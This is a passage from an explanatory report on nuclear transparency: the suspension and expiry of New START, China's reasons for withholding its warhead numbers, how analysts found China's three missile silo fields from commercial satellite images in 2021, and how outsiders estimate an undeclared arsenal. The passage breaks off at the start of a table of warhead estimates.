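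President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks before Russia would return. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. Russia justified the suspension by accusing the United States of a material breach and citing a fundamental change of circumstances. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

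According to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), Russia stopped sending data updates, notifications and recordings of the signals that missiles broadcast during test flights. Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's three limits and give the notice of missile launches required by a separate 1988 agreement.

The United States responded with countermeasures, which are breaches that international law permits to push another country back into compliance, provided they are proportionate and reversible. It withheld its own data update on 30 March. From 1 June it also withheld most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped providing test-flight recordings.

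In between, on 15 May, the State Department published the three American totals for 1 March, including the 1,419. The column for Russia read "Not provided." The department described the public figures as a small portion of the data it was withholding from Moscow. Russian officials could read the published totals, but they no longer received the lists of bases and missiles that would have let them check those totals. Washington has published no treaty totals since.

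These events show how much a binding exchange depends on reciprocity. Unlike the yearly release of the stockpile total, the duty to share data had survived both Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and a change of president in Washington. But the treaty gave neither side a way to compel the other. Once Russia stopped, the United States withheld its own update within six weeks, and the last figures to come out were published voluntarily.

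### Expiry in 2026

The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two countries had used it in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include the data exchange or the inspections. President Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied.

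Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, describes a last attempt to continue New START informally. American and Russian representatives reportedly discussed a six-month understanding at talks in Abu Dhabi. A Russian spokesman confirmed the discussions, but US officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without such an agreement. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the treaty's limits for as long as the United States did.

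Even if both countries keep to the limits, neither can easily prove it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* notes that without inspections, the State Department had already failed to confirm Russian compliance with the warhead limit in three consecutive annual reports, though it detected no large breach. Satellites can show whether a silo exists, but they are much less useful for determining how many warheads the missile inside carries.

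China was never a party to New START or to any other agreement limiting long-range nuclear weapons. In his February 2026 speech, DiNanno correctly said that the treaty had covered "exactly zero" Chinese weapons and that China makes no declarations. Under New START, a new silo counted from the moment its door was first installed and closed, and the owner had five days to report it. If Russia had built a new silo field while the exchange was working, it would have had to notify Washington of each silo. China had no such obligation, so it did not violate a treaty by staying silent about its own silos.

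## What China says about its nuclear forces and why it withholds numbers

China has published much about when it would use nuclear weapons but almost nothing about how many it has. Its officials argue that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first, and that a small force is safer when an enemy cannot count it. The case for hiding the number was strong in the early 1990s, when China had about 20 warheads that could reach the United States, but it is weaker now that China has an estimated 620 warheads and hundreds of missile silos.

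### What Beijing publishes

China's best-known commitment is no first use, a promise to use nuclear weapons only if another country uses them first. It made this promise after its first nuclear test in 1964. It has also promised never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none. In January 1994 it sent a draft treaty to the other four recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain and France) under which all five would renounce first use against one another. In July 2024 it was still asking them to agree.

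Outsiders cannot check a promise like this in advance, so the best evidence comes from what Chinese officers write for each other. Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, studied Chinese military textbooks and journals and found that the missile force plans and trains assuming an enemy will strike first with nuclear weapons. They concluded that the promise does constrain operations. But some of the Chinese writers they read thought a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces, or on the Three Gorges Dam, could prompt a nuclear response.

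The Chinese government says only that it keeps the size of its nuclear forces at the "minimum level" its security requires. That minimum depends on what rivals build, so the phrase could describe an arsenal of 200 warheads or one of 1,000. According to Fravel and Medeiros, the government did not set out an official nuclear strategy until a 2006 defence white paper, 42 years after its first test. It described the strategy as "self-defensive" and the force as "lean and effective".

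The white paper of 27 November 2025 was the Chinese government's first comprehensive statement on arms control since outside analysts found the three silo fields in 2021. It was also the first white paper on the subject since 2005, according to Rust (2025) in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*. Rust thinks more detailed disclosure was never likely.

In the paper, China's State Council Information Office does admit that China is improving its early warning, its command and control, the speed of its response, the survivability of its weapons and the ability of its missiles to get past defences. It indirectly gives a reason by blaming "a certain country", which can only be the United States, for strengthening its nuclear forces, abandoning the treaty that limited missile defences and pursuing a global defence system called Golden Dome. Liang considers this the closest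 the paper comes to acknowledging the buildup.

The paper lists a few concrete acts of openness. China told the countries concerned before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and it has an agreement with Russia on announcing missile launches. But the paper's nuclear section gives no figures for warheads, missiles, submarines or launchers, and it doesn't mention the silos. The table compares the paper with Liang's summary of the US Defense Department's annual report on the Chinese military, which came out less than four weeks after the paper.

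| | Chinese white paper, November 2025 | US Defense Department report, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | "Minimum level", no number | Low 600s, possibly 1,000 by 2030 |
| New silo fields | Not mentioned | Missiles in about 100 silos |
| Early warning and rapid response | China is improving both | China is working towards launching its missiles before an enemy's first warhead lands |
| Low-yield warheads | Not mentioned | China is seeking them |
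| Arms control | The largest arsenals should shrink first | China shows "no appetite" for talks |

The two documents rarely contradict each other, because the Chinese one makes so few factual claims about the force.

### The claim to the smallest arsenal

Chinese officials were once a little more forthcoming. In April 2004 the Foreign Ministry released a fact sheet, *China: Nuclear Disarmament and Reduction* (2004), which stated that among the nuclear powers China had carried out the fewest tests and "possesses the smallest nuclear arsenal". The ministry gave the exact number of tests, 45, but did not say how many warheads China had.

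The ranking was still informative because Britain was generally thought to have about 200 warheads. Arms Control Wonk's *How Many Chinese Nuclear Weapons Redux 3* (2005), a blog post by the nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis, called the ranking the first official public statement on the size of China's arsenal and inferred that China had fewer than 200 warheads. Most estimates at the time were around 400, though Lewis preferred a figure of about 100. His inference holds only if the ministry was counting the same things as the British, and the fact sheet does not define "arsenal". If the ministry meant only warheads ready for use, China could have had more in storage.

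Sha Zukang, then China's senior arms control official, had made the same claim in 2001. Lewis suspected this was Sha's own remark rather than an agreed position, because on other occasions Sha quoted only Western estimates and said he didn't personally know the number.

The claim is no longer true. Zhang puts the arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019, which is above Britain's current ceiling of 260. The government repeated in its 2025 white paper that China has conducted the fewest tests, but left out the claim about the arsenal. The government seems to have been willing to reveal China's rank while the rank helped its diplomacy.

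### The demand that the largest arsenals shrink first

China usually answers requests for arms control by saying that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm. In the white paper, the government asks them for "drastic and substantive" cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It says other nuclear powers should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but the paper doesn't define those conditions or specify how far the American and Russian arsenals would have to fall.

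The complaint about unequal forces has some merit. If the United States and China each gave up 500 warheads, the United States would still have about 3,200 and China about 120. A freeze at today's numbers would make the American advantage permanent. By January 2026 estimates, the American stockpile is about six times as large as China's, and the Russian one about seven times. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng 2026) overstates the gap by describing China's stockpile as nearly 10 times smaller than the American and Russian ones.

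The demand is a weaker reason for withholding the number. A country can publish a total without cutting anything, and a low figure would support China's claim that its force is not comparable. Britain and France have published figures for arsenals smaller than China's is now, although both have since become more secretive. Openness was perhaps less risky for them because they had missile submarines, which are hard to find at sea even for an enemy who knows how many warheads they carry. China has relied mainly on land-based missiles.

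### How uncertainty protects a small force

Chinese officials also give a military reason. Fu Cong, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that China's strategy required "a certain degree of ambiguity in terms of its numbers", according to the South China Morning Post. He added that the United States was hostile to China and had a huge arsenal. In a discussion with American and Russian speakers, a Chinese general named Yao argued that China needed some opaqueness because its force was small and it had a no-first-use policy, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

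China's reasoning starts from its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which means its forces must be able to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. China's leaders thought limited retaliation would be enough to deter an attack. Deng Xiaoping said in 1983 that a country that tried to destroy China would "suffer some retaliation", and he thought a few weapons were enough to restrain a superpower.

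An attacker would therefore have to destroy all or very nearly all of China's missiles, since one surviving missile could destroy a city. It would need to know where the missiles were and how many there were, because without the total it could not tell when it had found them all.

Suppose an attacker has located 20 Chinese missiles and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying all 20 is about 82 percent. If it also thinks there is a one-in-three chance that China has five more missiles it has not found, its estimated chance of destroying China's whole force falls to about 55 percent, even if those five missiles don't exist. These figures are invented, and 99 percent is generous to the attacker, but they show how doubt about the total can partly substitute for extra missiles.

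Wu Riqiang, a Chinese political scientist, calls this effect "first strike uncertainty". In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he defines it as keeping the other side from being confident of a completely successful disarming strike, and adds that the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter. To measure how much of this uncertainty China could rely on, he later built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) and applied it to a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and to American attacks in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Wu concluded that Chinese leaders had a very low standard for effective deterrence. If he is right, secrecy mattered a great deal in those years, because the force could not offer much assurance by itself.

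Chinese military texts are consistent with this. Fravel and Medeiros found that early Chinese doctrine, from the 1980s, held that the force would survive largely through decoys and ambiguity about its size and location. A 1987 strategy textbook called for mobile missiles and more bases so that an enemy could not work out the launch sites. Li Bin, a Chinese physicist and arms control scholar whom they cite, says the force's purpose is to counter nuclear coercion. For that purpose, the number of missiles that would survive matters less than whether a rival feels confident enough to make threats.

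The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman make a more general version of this argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying with an agreement, but not so much that it exposes the state to attack. Where no arrangement can do both, both sides keep arming even though they would save money by stopping. The problem is worse for the weaker side, since a stronger rival can do more with what it learns.

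Their theory is about monitoring, and publishing a total involves no monitoring. American planners could not confirm an official Chinese figure, so they would still have to allow for hidden missiles. Publishing a total alone would therefore reduce an attacker's uncertainty only a little, even for a small force. An itemised list that inspectors could check, like the one under New START, would reduce it much more.

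Brendan Green and Austin Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) examines when states show their military capabilities. Showing a weapon can deter or impress a rival, but it also lets the rival prepare a response, so a state has more reason to hide what an opponent could easily counter. China's behaviour fits this fairly well, since a rival that knows a missile exists still has to find it. China displayed a new version of its DF-31 long-range missile at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but did not reveal how many it has or where they are.

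Strategy may not explain all of the secrecy, though. Some of the diplomats who decline to give a number may not know it. Fravel and Medeiros write that many missile officers could not tell their families what they specialised in, and that secrecy hampered debate even between government departments. According to Semafor, the China scholar Tong Zhao wrote in 2026 that many top Chinese officials and experts still do not know the government's nuclear strategy.

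China's secrecy also stems from distrust of arms control. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, its government called the previous year's partial test ban treaty a "big fraud" meant to protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* traces China's continuing suspicion of arms control to this period and cites it as one reason Beijing puts secrecy ahead of reassuring other countries.

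These attitudes can change. Li (2015) lists transparency among the most obvious recent changes in Chinese nuclear policy. In the two decades before he wrote, China had begun to publish white papers and its officials had joined international negotiations. But China mostly explained more about its policy, and the government has since stopped giving even its one indication of the size of its nuclear forces.

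### Whether the argument holds for 600 warheads

The force that China wanted to hide has changed. By 2010 Fravel and Medeiros thought the force's survival depended less on ambiguity about numbers and locations and more on mobile missiles that China could hide. They also saw little evidence that China planned to go beyond 500 warheads, but the buildup has made that judgement out of date. Since 2020 China has built about 320 fixed silos in three desert fields, and anyone can find them on commercial satellite images.

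Large numbers protect a force in a different way. If all 320 silos held missiles and an attacker had the same 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 4 percent chance of destroying them all. If the chance for each were 95 percent, an average of 16 missiles would survive. China would get this protection by keeping the silos full, without having to hide anything.

The silos are apparently not all full. The Defense Department believes that about 100 hold missiles. Secrecy about which ones still helps China, because an attacker that did not know would have to target every silo. At two warheads per silo, that would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. If the attacker knew which silos were loaded, about 200 would be enough. Secrecy also still protects missiles on trucks, because an attacker that does not know how many trucks there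 are cannot tell whether it has found them all.

China therefore has a good military reason to withhold a list of loaded silos or a count of its mobile launchers. It has a much weaker reason to withhold its national total of warheads. The total would not show where any missile is, and the US government already estimates that it is in the low 600s. Publishing it might help the designers of a missile defence by suggesting the most warheads they would have to stop. But they would care more about the force of 2035 than the present one, and China could publish today's number without revealing its plans.

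Those plans are the main subject of disagreement. Zhang argues from Chinese-language sources that the buildup follows an old rule of sizing the force against whichever country China's leaders see as the main threat. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could hit back at Soviet cities, it stopped building missiles and producing material for warheads. That force could barely retaliate against the United States, then close to being an ally. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and its leaders settled the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. In Zhang's account, their chief worry was that American weapons could destroy most of China's missiles and American defences could stop the rest.

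Other work supports parts of this. Before China built the silos, Cunningham and Fravel warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that new American capabilities might put strong pressure on China to enlarge its force. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) found that most Chinese authors think a "medium" nuclear power does not need an arsenal as large as the American or Russian one, as long as each side remains vulnerable to the other. These Chinese authors also think the weaker side has to upgrade if the stronger one threatens this mutual vulnerability.

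Zhang reports that some American officials and analysts think China wants parity with the United States, or a force for coercing its neighbours or fighting a limited nuclear war. On this view, Beijing conceals its numbers because they would reveal these aims. The warhead estimates don't support parity so far. Even 1,000 warheads in 2030 would be little more than a quarter of the current American stockpile, and the Defense Department reports that China has been producing warheads more slowly than before. But China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States, and it could fill its empty silos later.

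Tong Zhao's explanation in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) falls between these positions. He attributes much of the rivalry to gaps in perception, with each government believing it is only responding to the other. To judge whether a nuclear strategy is aggressive, Chinese analysts ask if a state would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and if it hopes to win a nuclear war. They think both are true of the United States. American strategists see a large, unexplained Chinese expansion and expect Beijing to threaten nuclear escalation if it were losing a conventional war.

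In the essay that Semafor summarises, Zhao also argues that China had a political motive: its leaders thought their apparent weakness was encouraging American assertiveness, and they wanted to make the US less confident in its dominance. If so, Beijing had a reason to let others see the silos, because it could impress Washington without publishing a number or committing itself to one.

Zhang's account explains the timing and the emphasis on survivability better than the parity theory does, but it offers other countries little reassurance, because he expects the eventual size of the force to depend heavily on which missile defences and other weapons the United States builds. A government that sizes its force this way may have no final number to announce, and might not want to be held to one. An earlier paper by Zhao for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) questioned whether China still aimed only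 for nuclear stability with the United States.

China's silence about where its buildup will end has disadvantages for China too. The Belfer Center's *Opportunities for U.S.–China Nuclear Tension‑Reduction* warns that a buildup with no sign of where it is heading will force the United States to assume the worst and respond. The response could include more of the missile defences that, in Zhang's account, drove the buildup. Overestimating China's force probably made American planners more cautious when China had 20 long-range missiles, but it may now lead them to build more.

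### Talks between 2023 and 2026

China and the United States discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023 for the first time in nearly five years. They did not hold a second round, and in 2024 China suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A Chinese official said the United States had "seriously compromised" the political atmosphere the talks needed.

Feng sees this as bargaining, with Beijing offering talks, or threatening to leave them, to win concessions on other matters. He points out that a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan has waited nearly a year for President Trump's approval. The delay fits his reading, though Trump could have other reasons for it. Chinese leaders may also consider arms sales to Taiwan a greater threat than the absence of talks. Either way, China was willing to withdraw from talks about nuclear risks over an unrelated dispute. Russia had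 done much the same when it suspended New START over Ukraine.

The United States and China quietly resumed contacts in 2026. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from September that the two governments had been discussing China's growing arsenal and an American accusation about nuclear testing. The United States alleges that China set off a nuclear explosion as powerful as 10 tons of conventional explosive in June 2020, in violation of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests.

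CNN then reported on 6 October that the Trump administration had discussed letting each country visit the other's nuclear test site, and that China had proposed similar visits to nuclear weapons laboratories. Three days later, senior Chinese officials told Arms Control Today that they had not proposed reciprocal visits. Their denial doesn't settle whether the Americans raised the idea of visiting test sites. Neither government has published a proposal, so the report is weak evidence that China has become more willing to accept inspection.

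Officials from the five recognised nuclear powers also met in New York that week, in a format that began in 2010. None of the governments has described the results. On 8 October an American official, Christopher Yeaw, repeated the testing accusation at a public event. Several diplomats called his presentation confrontational.

On 19 November President Xi Jinping hosted Presidents Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders in this format. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated the five powers' 2022 declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement included no steps to limit arsenals and no commitment to share data.

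In remarks that the state news agency Xinhua released before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, as Chinese leaders usually do, but he did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate. He may have been signalling flexibility, or he may have left out the demand because it would have been awkward while he was hosting the two leaders it was aimed at.

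Trump's account suggests that China still makes the demand. He told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his. Chinese officials have not confirmed this, but if his account is accurate, China has put a number on the cuts it wants, which it did not do in the 2025 white paper. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times the Chinese total.

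Two months before the summit, Zhao saw little prospect of arms control agreements in the near future and recommended smaller steps, including specific transparency measures. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the new dialogue useful but badly insufficient, and urges all five powers to freeze the size of their nuclear forces. A freeze on warheads would need a starting figure for each country, and China has never given one.

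## How the silo fields were found in 2021

Outside analysts found China's three new missile silo fields within about six weeks in the summer of 2021, using satellite images that anyone can buy or download. China had not announced the fields and has barely acknowledged them since. The images showed where the silos were and roughly how many China was building, but outsiders still can't confirm from commercial images whether the silos hold missiles.

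### The pattern at Jilantai

The analysts knew what to look for because China had already built similar silos at Jilantai, a missile training area that covers nearly 2,090 square kilometres of desert and mountains in Inner Mongolia. Kristensen described four new silos there in September 2019. By February 2021 he had found at least 16, as he reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *China’s Expanding Missile Training Area*.

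Chinese builders covered each site with a shelter while they worked. The first shelters at Jilantai were solid, like large garages, but in early 2021 they switched to inflatable domes like those used over tennis courts. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* explains that the domes hid technical details from satellites but also protected the work. Winter temperatures at Jilantai can fall below -25°C, cold enough for fresh concrete to freeze and crack.

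The domes also made the silos easier to find. A typical dome covers about 4,100 square metres, while the lid of one of these silos is only about six metres across. In a satellite image with three-metre pixels, the lid would be two pixels wide and the dome about 20.

Kristensen looked for new structures at Jilantai in free, coarser images from Europe's Sentinel satellites, because detailed images from Maxar, an American satellite company, cost too much to use over large areas. He then used Maxar's images to examine the places where he found them. He also suggested that China might later build silo clusters elsewhere, though it had already been building one near the city of Yumen for almost a year.

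### Three finds in six weeks

Decker Eveleth found the Yumen field. He was a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California and had been working with Jeffrey Lewis on a list of China's missile units and their locations. The two spent weeks studying images of north-western China from Planet, a company whose small satellites photographed the area almost daily at three-metre resolution.

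In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) say they recognised the shelters from similar ones at Jilantai. Some images also showed a circular pit before the shelter went up. Neighbouring sites were about three kilometres apart, presumably so that one nuclear warhead could not destroy two silos. Trenches, probably for communications cables, connected each possible launch control centre to ten silos.

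They argue that detailed images alone could not have revealed the field, because each one covers only about 30 square miles. With silos three kilometres apart, one image would show roughly ten. An analyst who didn't already know where to look would have had to buy images covering a vast desert.

The Washington Post (2021) first reported the discovery on 30 June with a count of 119 sites, while Lewis and Eveleth's own article gives 120. The two analysts initially said that construction began after February 2021, but when they rechecked older images, they found that it had started in March 2020 and that they had missed the early work.

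Matt Korda found the second field, near Hami in eastern Xinjiang, also in Planet images, and FAS announced it on 26 July. According to Yeni Safak's *US scientists claim China building 2nd missile silo field*, builders had so far put domes over at least 14 silos. The widely reported figure of about 110 was therefore a projection of the field's eventual total.

On 12 August Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research group, reported a third field, near Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia. His report, *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, used free Sentinel images taken between May and August and counted at least 29 sites, 13 of them with domes. Unlike Yumen, the area had no publicly known missile unit nearby, so Lee identified the sites as likely silos from their spacing, excavation patterns and domes. Chinese missile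 units usually have launchers in multiples of six or 12, so he expected at least 30 to 36 silos; the field eventually had 90.

| Field | Found by | Announced in 2021 | Images | First count | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | Decker Eveleth, James Martin Center | 30 June | Planet | 119 | 120 |
| Hami | Matt Korda, FAS | 26 July | Planet | About 110, projected | 110 |
| Hanggin Banner (also called Ordos or Yulin) | Rod Lee, China Aerospace Studies Institute | 12 August | Sentinel-2 | At least 29 | 90 |

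The later counts add up to 320 silos. That total excludes the training silos at Jilantai and 30 silos that China is building in mountainous areas for its older, liquid-fuelled DF-5 missiles.

FAS's publications are inconsistent about whether Yumen or Hami has 120 silos. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives Yumen 120 and Hami 110 in the text but reverses the numbers in a table of missile brigades, and the 2026 edition does the same. Yumen is almost certainly the larger field, because Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 sites there before anyone had reported Hami, and Kristensen and Korda (2021) gave the same figures as the later text. Someone probably switched the rows in the table by mistake.

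### What the images could not show

A closed silo looks the same from above whether or not it has a missile inside. The analysts could count silos, but in 2021 they could not tell how many missiles China planned to buy for them.

They also did not know which missile the silos were for. Lewis and Eveleth thought it was probably the DF-41, which can carry several warheads. If it was instead the DF-31A, which probably carries one, the same number of silos would mean far fewer warheads.

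The images also could not rule out more fields, so even a correct count for the three fields might be incomplete for the country. FAS noted in late 2021 that nobody had spotted other dome complexes on this scale in China, but warned that analysts might not yet have found all the relevant sites.

Other kinds of imaging helped only a little. In July 2021 the satellite company Capella Space used radar to look through one of the domes at Yumen. The image showed activity in the centre, where analysts expected the silo to be, but little detail beyond the frame of the airlock.

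### Competing explanations in 2021

Lewis leaned strongly towards the view that China was playing a shell game, moving a small number of missiles among many silos. Eveleth, who had found the field, was neutral. The United States had proposed a similar shell game in the late 1970s, hiding 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter.

The layout at Yumen supported Lewis's interpretation because it looked more like the American plan than like other Chinese missile bases. Lewis and Eveleth also cited a 1992 academic article reporting that China had once dug shallow fake silos to protect its DF-5s. Eveleth (2023) later cast doubt on that precedent, writing in *People's Liberation Army Rocket Force Order of Battle 2023* that he has seen no evidence that the fake silos exist.

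Kristensen and Korda also doubted the shell game because China was building several fields when a single large one should be enough. The objection is sensible but not decisive, since every extra silo forces an attacker to use more warheads.

Eveleth's 2023 study gives better evidence both for and against the idea that China would fill all its new silos. He counted 14 silos at Jilantai, more than he says any comparable American or Soviet site ever had, and thought China might be using ten of them to practise moving missiles around. But the US Defense Department reported a rise in Chinese missile production that seemed to match the number of new silos, which suggested that China wanted at least the option of filling them all.

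Many others saw the fields as a real expansion of the arsenal. Admiral Charles Richard, who then led US Strategic Command, called it a "strategic breakout". Kristensen and Korda thought China was moving from a minimum deterrent to a "medium" one, probably for several reasons. The expansion would help China's missiles survive a first strike and get past missile defences. It would also let China launch faster, because solid-fuel missiles in silos can launch much faster than the old DF-5s, which crews have to fuel first.

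*New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) collected other views. Caitlin Talmadge of Georgetown University thought China wanted to make the United States more vulnerable to nuclear retaliation, which would make it harder for Washington to defend its Asian allies. Tong Zhao already suspected that China's motive was political and that it expected a bigger arsenal to make its rivals show more restraint.

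If Zhao was right, China may have wanted others to see the fields. A shell game would also require an enemy to know about the empty silos. The construction is some evidence that China wanted the fields to be seen. China had hidden its older DF-5 silos under grass covers and fake greenhouses, but it built the new fields in open desert, mostly in regular grids.

More likely, China accepted that others would see the silo fields. The three fields cover almost 3,000 square kilometres, and Beijing could hardly have expected to hide that much construction from American spy satellites. If China had wanted to send a message, it could have announced the fields or at least confirmed them once the analysts had published.

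### China's response

The Washington Post emailed and faxed China's Foreign Ministry and its embassy in Washington about the Yumen field and received no reply. On 30 July, four days after FAS announced the Hami field, the ministry told the Associated Press that it was not aware of the situation.

The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times was less restrained and condemned the Yumen report. Its editor at the time, Hu Xijin, pointed to American warships and warplanes near China and argued that China "must fully step up construction of its military force and nuclear deterrence", according to The Globe and Mail's *China is building hundreds more missile silos, U.S. warns*. As a newspaper editor, Hu could not confirm the silos on the government's behalf.

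Some people claimed the sites were wind farms. Kristensen and Korda mention the claim without attributing it to anyone, so it isn't evidence of an official Chinese denial.

FAS checked the claim and found Chinese windmill sites with a similar pattern, but the windmills were much closer together, and more detailed images showed smaller and very different structures. There was also some evidence that windmills were being built between the silos at Yumen. That would not have shown that the silos were fake, because some American missile silos also stand close to windmills.

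Stronger evidence emerged as builders removed the shelters, more than 40 of them by late 2021 across Jilantai and the new fields, including at least 29 at Yumen. Analysts could see what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds where the shelters had stood, with small buildings beside them and roads wide enough for missile trucks to turn. These features matched the silos at Jilantai, where a Maxar image from that summer seemed to show a crew loading a missile.

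The American government also treated the sites as silos. In WTOP's *China appears to be expanding its nuclear capabilities, new report says* (2021), a US spokesperson said the build-up had become "more difficult to hide" despite China's "obfuscation". American officials had warned about Chinese nuclear expansion for years without giving the public details, but the analysts provided evidence that others could check.

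Chinese officials have since dismissed the Defense Department's annual reports as exaggerated, but Kristensen and colleagues note that the government has not denied building the fields. It may have come closest to acknowledging them at the September 2025 parade in Beijing, where one vehicle carried a missile canister marked "DF-31BJ". The "J" probably stands for *jing*, which means "well" and is also the Chinese military's term for a silo.

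### Evidence of missiles in the silos

The builders removed the last inflatable shelters from Yumen in February 2022 and from Hami that August, which suggests they had finished the most sensitive work. In early 2024, however, news reports described an American intelligence finding that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that did not open properly. That April and May, FAS saw new covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for crews to load missiles underneath, so the crews were probably repairing or replacing the lids.

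The Defense Department reported in December 2024 that China had loaded "at least some" missiles at the three fields. Kristensen and colleagues cautiously assumed about ten missiles per field. A year later, the department assessed that more than 100 silos were "likely loaded" with DF-31-family missiles.

If this is correct, it largely settles which missile the silos are for. Kristensen and colleagues assume that missiles of this family carry one warhead each, so the fields would add fewer warheads than many analysts feared in 2021. But the assessment doesn't show whether the missiles have their warheads fitted in peacetime. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles. It has built tunnels near the Hami field and is digging more at Yumen, but outsiders don't know whether they are for warheads.

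Outside analysts have been unable to confirm the figure of 100. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that FAS regularly monitors the fields but had not found enough evidence to support the figure. He suggests that the department may have relied on human sources or intercepted communications. FAS had thoroughly searched different types of images from several companies by July 2026 and still had not seen widespread loading.

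The department may still be right, since a crew could load a missile between satellite passes or under cloud. But the public has to take its figure on trust, much as it does China's claim to keep only a minimum force.

The shell game also remains possible. The department's 2025 report estimates that China has 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, which would leave at least 150 launchers empty. China may be leaving silos empty on purpose or still producing missiles for them. Eveleth points out that if China ran a shell game properly, with dummy canisters and fake maintenance, outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell which silos were armed.

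According to the Defense Department, China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre into western China in December 2024. A force that planned to launch before incoming warheads arrived would need to be able to do this. The test had received very little public attention. As Korda relays it, the brief account in the department's report doesn't identify the training centre or show that the missiles came from silos.

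Construction around the fields has continued. Statement's *China builds desert network to protect nuclear missiles* describes satellite images, reviewed by Reuters, of more than 80 pads that mobile missile launchers or air-defence batteries could use. The network also includes bunkers and communications sites. The network makes it less likely that China built the fields only for show, because it would have little reason to defend silos so heavily if it planned to leave them empty.

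### What secrecy protected

China's secrecy delayed public discovery of the fields but did not prevent it. The Yumen field went unreported for about 15 months after construction began, Hami for about five and Hanggin Banner for three or four. Yumen was harder to notice because most of the work there was done after February 2021, but analysts also got faster once they knew the pattern. Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* has since used the slope, depth of bedrock, land cover and distance to railways at the three fields to suggest where China might build next.

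China could not hide the location or number of the silos by staying silent, because construction took many months in the open and satellite companies kept the old images. It has been much more successful at hiding what is inside them, because loading a missile takes far less time than building a silo, and commercial satellites can't see inside once the lid closes.

The protection is weaker against Washington, which has sources that private analysts lack. If the Defense Department is right about the 100 loaded silos, China's secrecy has hidden the loading from the public but not from its main rival. But the department has published only a rough minimum and has not said which silos are loaded. It may not know, or it may be withholding the answer to protect its sources.

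## How outsiders count an arsenal that is not declared

Analysts make their best estimate of an undeclared arsenal by counting the launchers they can see and assuming a number of warheads for each. They set a ceiling by working out how many warheads the state could have built from its plutonium and enriched uranium. Estimates of undeclared AI chips draw on similar evidence from visible data centres and factory sales.

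Counting China's launchers gives about 450 warheads, excluding any assigned to the new silos, and estimating its fissile material gives a ceiling of roughly 1,100. The widely quoted figure of 620 depends partly on a total that the US Defense Department published without releasing the evidence for it.

### Counting launchers

Analysts do the same sum for each type of missile, submarine or bomber and then add up the results:

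warheads = launchers × share with a nuclear role × warheads per launcher

Satellite images and military parades give a fairly good idea of the number of launchers, but the share with a nuclear role and the number of warheads per launcher are mostly matters of judgement. For example, the DF-26 is a regional missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen and colleagues count about 300 DF-26 launchers, assume that a third have a nuclear role, and assign one warhead to each of those, which makes 100 warheads. They assign three warheads to each of 28 mobile DF-41 launchers, which makes 84.

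They also add warheads that they think China has built for missiles not yet in service. The table compares their last two estimates.

| | Launchers, 2026 | Warheads, 2025 estimate | Warheads, 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 regional missiles | 300 | 100 | 100 |
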